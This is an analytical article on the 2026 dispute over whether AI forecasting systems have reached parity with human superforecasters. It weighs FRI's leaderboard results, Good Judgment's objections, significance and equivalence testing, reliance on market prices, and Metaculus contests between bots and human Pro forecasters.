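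By March 2026 some commentators were declaring parity because four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) preliminary leaderboard, which ranks new systems on dataset questions alone during their 50-day wait. By mid-April, as more questions resolved, only one of the four still did, and Good Judgment dismissed the earlier result as noise in a small sample. The results were noisy, but the commentators were nearly right about dataset questions, on which FRI later dated parity to May.

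## The July 2026 report of parity and the dispute over it

On 16 July 2026, FRI reported that several AI systems had probably matched the superforecasters on the overall score. It also announced a new superforecaster round for the fall. As of 5 December 2026, FRI had published no results from that round, so the dispute still depends on forecasts that 39 people made in July 2024.

In the most recent published scores, the superforecasters had a Brier Index of 68.9% and the best AI system had 68.8%. Harford (2026) reported these figures in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, a Financial Times column from mid-September. The gap in Brier scores is about 0.0006, which would close in two weeks at the October 2025 rate of improvement. Language models with no special tuning scored a little over 61%, below the public's 62.8%.

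### What FRI reported

In early July the blogger Scott Alexander declared that *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) responded with results from its Tournament leaderboard. FRI compared each leading system's overall score with the superforecasters' and found no statistically significant difference for systems from three developers. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. The superforecasters' median forecast was still in the top row of the table FRI posted on X, reproduced in de Neufville (2026), *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

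FRI dated parity on dataset questions to May. On market questions, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry now ranked above the superforecasters. FRI considered the market result more significant because models have a natural advantage on dataset questions, where much of the work is looking up data and calculating how often something has happened before. Market questions more often require judgment about one-off events.

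Seventeen entries also ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions, led by three from a company called Torchcast. FRI expects many of the 17 to stay ahead of the superforecasters because its analysis found that these early rankings are stable. FRI may be overconfident, because most of Google DeepMind's early leaders quickly fell in the rankings in the spring.

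FRI cautioned that the results could change as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It added that the benchmark can still measure progress, because AI systems may go on to beat the superforecasters' score.

### Why a high p-value does not prove equality

Cassi's p-value of 0.41 means that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the system would fall at least this far behind by chance about 41% of the time. The result gives no reason to think that the superforecasters are better, but it does not show that the two are equal, because a test on too few questions can easily miss a real difference.

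Google DeepMind's p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 standard errors, if the errors are normally distributed. If the system's true gap were that large, a test at the usual 5% level would fail to detect it about 70% of the time.

In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would treat as unimportant. They then assume that the true difference is at least that large, rather than zero, and check whether the data rule that out. To show equivalence at the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must fit inside the margin.

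FRI set no margin for equivalence. The superforecasters' Brier score from 2024 is uncertain by about 0.010 in either direction, so no system could show that it was equivalent within a much smaller margin. More forecasts from AI systems would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human forecasts. Dominus points out that the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions together carry the same weight as their 521 dataset forecasts, so each market question counts about nine times as much. A new round would add the most precision if it included many more market questions.

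FRI's July standard is also easier to meet than the one in its projection, which required the trend to reach the superforecasters' score. Under the July standard, a system could be one standard error behind the superforecasters and still count as having probably reached parity.

### The age of the human forecasts

Good Judgment replied a week later, objecting mainly that FRI compares AI systems that keep improving with "a snapshot, not a live competitor". FRI accepts part of this objection. The first caveat in its report is that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

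The problem is worse for dataset questions, where the chain of models linking the 2024 forecasts to today's systems keeps getting longer. Market questions need no chain, but measuring forecasters against the market price assumes the market is equally hard to beat in every round. The superforecasters answered 57 of the resolved market questions, all from one round, while AI entries answered as many as 3,076 from 33 rounds, with no overlap. Cassi's lead over the market is more impressive than the superforecasters' was if traders have become more accurate since 2024, but less impressive if later rounds include more questions with few traders.

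Superforecasters may also have improved. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites a study of 991 people in which help from GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24–28% more accurate. Superforecasters might gain less because they start out more accurate, but de Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI for research. Superforecasters could therefore score better in a new round partly because AI has improved.

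The old score is the right target for judging the October 2025 projection, because FRI projected that models would reach that score. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI can match superforecasters working today. Good Judgment says it has not found language models equal to its superforecasters in its client work, but it concedes that the sample is small, and it has a financial interest in the answer because it sells their forecasts.

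Good Judgment expects the fall round to "reset the clock" without fixing the problem. It wants a continuing competition in which people and AI systems update their forecasts on questions chosen by public and private decision-makers.

### Questions that favour looking up data

Good Judgment also disputes FRI's view that market questions test judgment. FRI's two examples were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment calls these "dataset questions in market clothing" because sports databases and climate records settle them.

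Good Judgment confuses how a question is resolved with how hard it is to forecast. Any question that can be scored needs a record to settle it, and no database could show before the tournament how many goals Messi would score. Good Judgment's stronger argument is that its clients ask about new situations with little data. Past temperatures are a good guide to whether July will set a record, but forecasters may have nothing comparable for an emerging conflict.

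Many market questions also leave little room to beat the market. Dominus found that about half had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If such a price is accurate, the market's expected Brier score is below 0.05, so even a perfect forecaster could gain little. Any lead over the market therefore has to come mainly from the other half.

Parity on ordinary yes/no questions may not extend to conditional ones, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won an election. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that FRI tested conditional questions about a year earlier, and AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to in November thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. FRI is preparing a new test.

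### Luck among hundreds of entries

With hundreds of entries on the leaderboard, one could rank above the superforecasters by luck. In August 2026, Dominus examined this possibility by comparing 527 entries, including every one with at least 50 resolved market questions, with the market. For each entry, Dominus averaged the difference between its squared error and the market's, then resampled the questions 2,000 times to see how much that average could vary by chance.

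At the 5% level, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market and none was significantly more accurate, after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest:

| Forecaster | Difference from the market | 95% interval | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

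A negative difference means the forecast was more accurate than the market's. Dominus describes the 442 entries as doing worse than the price they were given, but the calculation uses the due-date price, which is more accurate. If it had used the price they were given, fewer entries would have failed, and both leads in the table would be about 0.008 larger on average.

The correction, known as Benjamini–Hochberg, limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass. With 527 tests, if only one entry stands out, its p-value must be below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001. Cassi's is 0.004, about 40 times that threshold. Dominus also notes that 90 entries were not significantly worse than the market before the correction. Two of those 90 appeared to beat the market, about as many as would do so by chance if none had any real advantage.

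Dominus nevertheless thinks it fair to read the two p-values without the correction, because FRI and Good Judgment had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, since FRI chose them as the human benchmark before they made any forecasts. But FRI singled out Cassi because it led the leaderboard, and Dominus's test included many of the same forecasts. A fair test of Cassi would use only questions that resolved after FRI named it.

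The table also shows Cassi leading the superforecasters by only 0.0047 on market questions. Judging by their two intervals, the standard error of that difference is about 0.012, so the lead is less than half a standard error.

### Reliance on market prices

Good Judgment also objected that FRI had not examined whether the leading systems forecast independently or merely combine market prices "with extra steps". In 2025, GPT-4.5 had closely copied the market prices it was shown. Dominus found that many forecasts from the top 30 entries were close to the market price. For one anonymous entry, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of it. This doesn't prove copying, because careful forecasters will often agree with the market when its price is near 0% or 100%.

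The scores themselves show how far copying could take a system. These are the Brier Indexes on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecast | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 76.6% |
| Superforecasters | 75.6% |
| Market price on the due date | 72.3% |
| Shown price, copied exactly | 70.9% |

Three-quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than a forecaster who copied the market price shown. Cassi scored well above both price baselines, so copying alone cannot explain its score, although luck could explain some of the difference. The superforecasters saw market prices too, so using them did not give AI systems an unfair advantage. Relying on prices would matter more outside the benchmark, where many questions have no market.

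### The Financial Times test

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's account, the test covered decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to stop the AI system from using information dated after each forecast. The AI system did as well as the market but no better. In explaining one forecast, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The newspaper concluded that the AI system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

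Good Judgment contrasts this with its superforecasters, who it says have consistently beaten the market on Federal Reserve rate decisions. In *‘Superforecasters’ tend to beat the market*, it quotes the Financial Times, which had reached the same conclusion in its own tracking. Before the Federal Reserve cut rates at its September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market in the low 90s, and the AI system below 90%.

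That example is weaker than it sounds. If the market put the chance of a cut at 92%, its Brier score was 0.0064, so the superforecasters did only 0.0064 better by being completely certain. Had there been no cut, they would have scored 1, the worst possible score, against about 0.85 for the market. The Federal Reserve normally holds eight rate meetings a year, so the test can have covered only about 14 decisions. It also used only one AI system, on one subject with unusually active markets. The result supports Good Judgment's concern about that system's dependence on market prices, but it does not show how Cassi's system or the others on ForecastBench would do.

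### Contests on the same questions

Metaculus avoids relying on an old human score by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. It selects its Pro forecasters for their record on the platform, and they are a different group from the 39 superforecasters.

In the spring 2026 contest, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, ten Pros had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them with one another. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the AI team by their scores on a separate set of questions. This avoids the selection problem in Dominus's test of Cassi, because bots that qualified by luck would be unlikely to be lucky again on the shared questions.

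When a yes/no question resolves yes, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability to the Pros'. A score of 0 means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the Pros were better. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability the Pros gave it, for example 49% where the Pros gave 60%.

| Season | Bots' score against Pros | 95% interval |
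|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result, with a p-value of 0.935. The summer interval in the table is estimated from that p-value.

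The spring result is better evidence that the two teams are equally accurate, even though the summer scores were closer. If Metaculus had chosen a margin of five points in advance, the spring result would have passed an equivalence test, but the summer result would have failed because its interval is too wide. Neither would have passed with a margin of three points.

The spring result also makes one of Good Judgment's arguments outdated. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's statement that Pros had led every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That was true of the results published by then, but Metaculus did not publish its spring analysis until September.

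In summer, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Metaculus warns that luck affects individual rankings more than the comparison between teams, because there are more competitors to rank. The team comparison also depends on which bots are chosen, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the Pros.

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to the public. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, reports that its system came third in the spring 2026 cup. On 20 August, with the summer cup still under way, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, against 621 for the best human. AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close, but compares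 the cup results to exhibition matches and does not treat them as proof of equality.

Cup rankings also depend on how many questions each forecaster answers. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring cup, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group. Results from the Metaculus (2026) fall cup will not be final until it ends on 1 January 2027.
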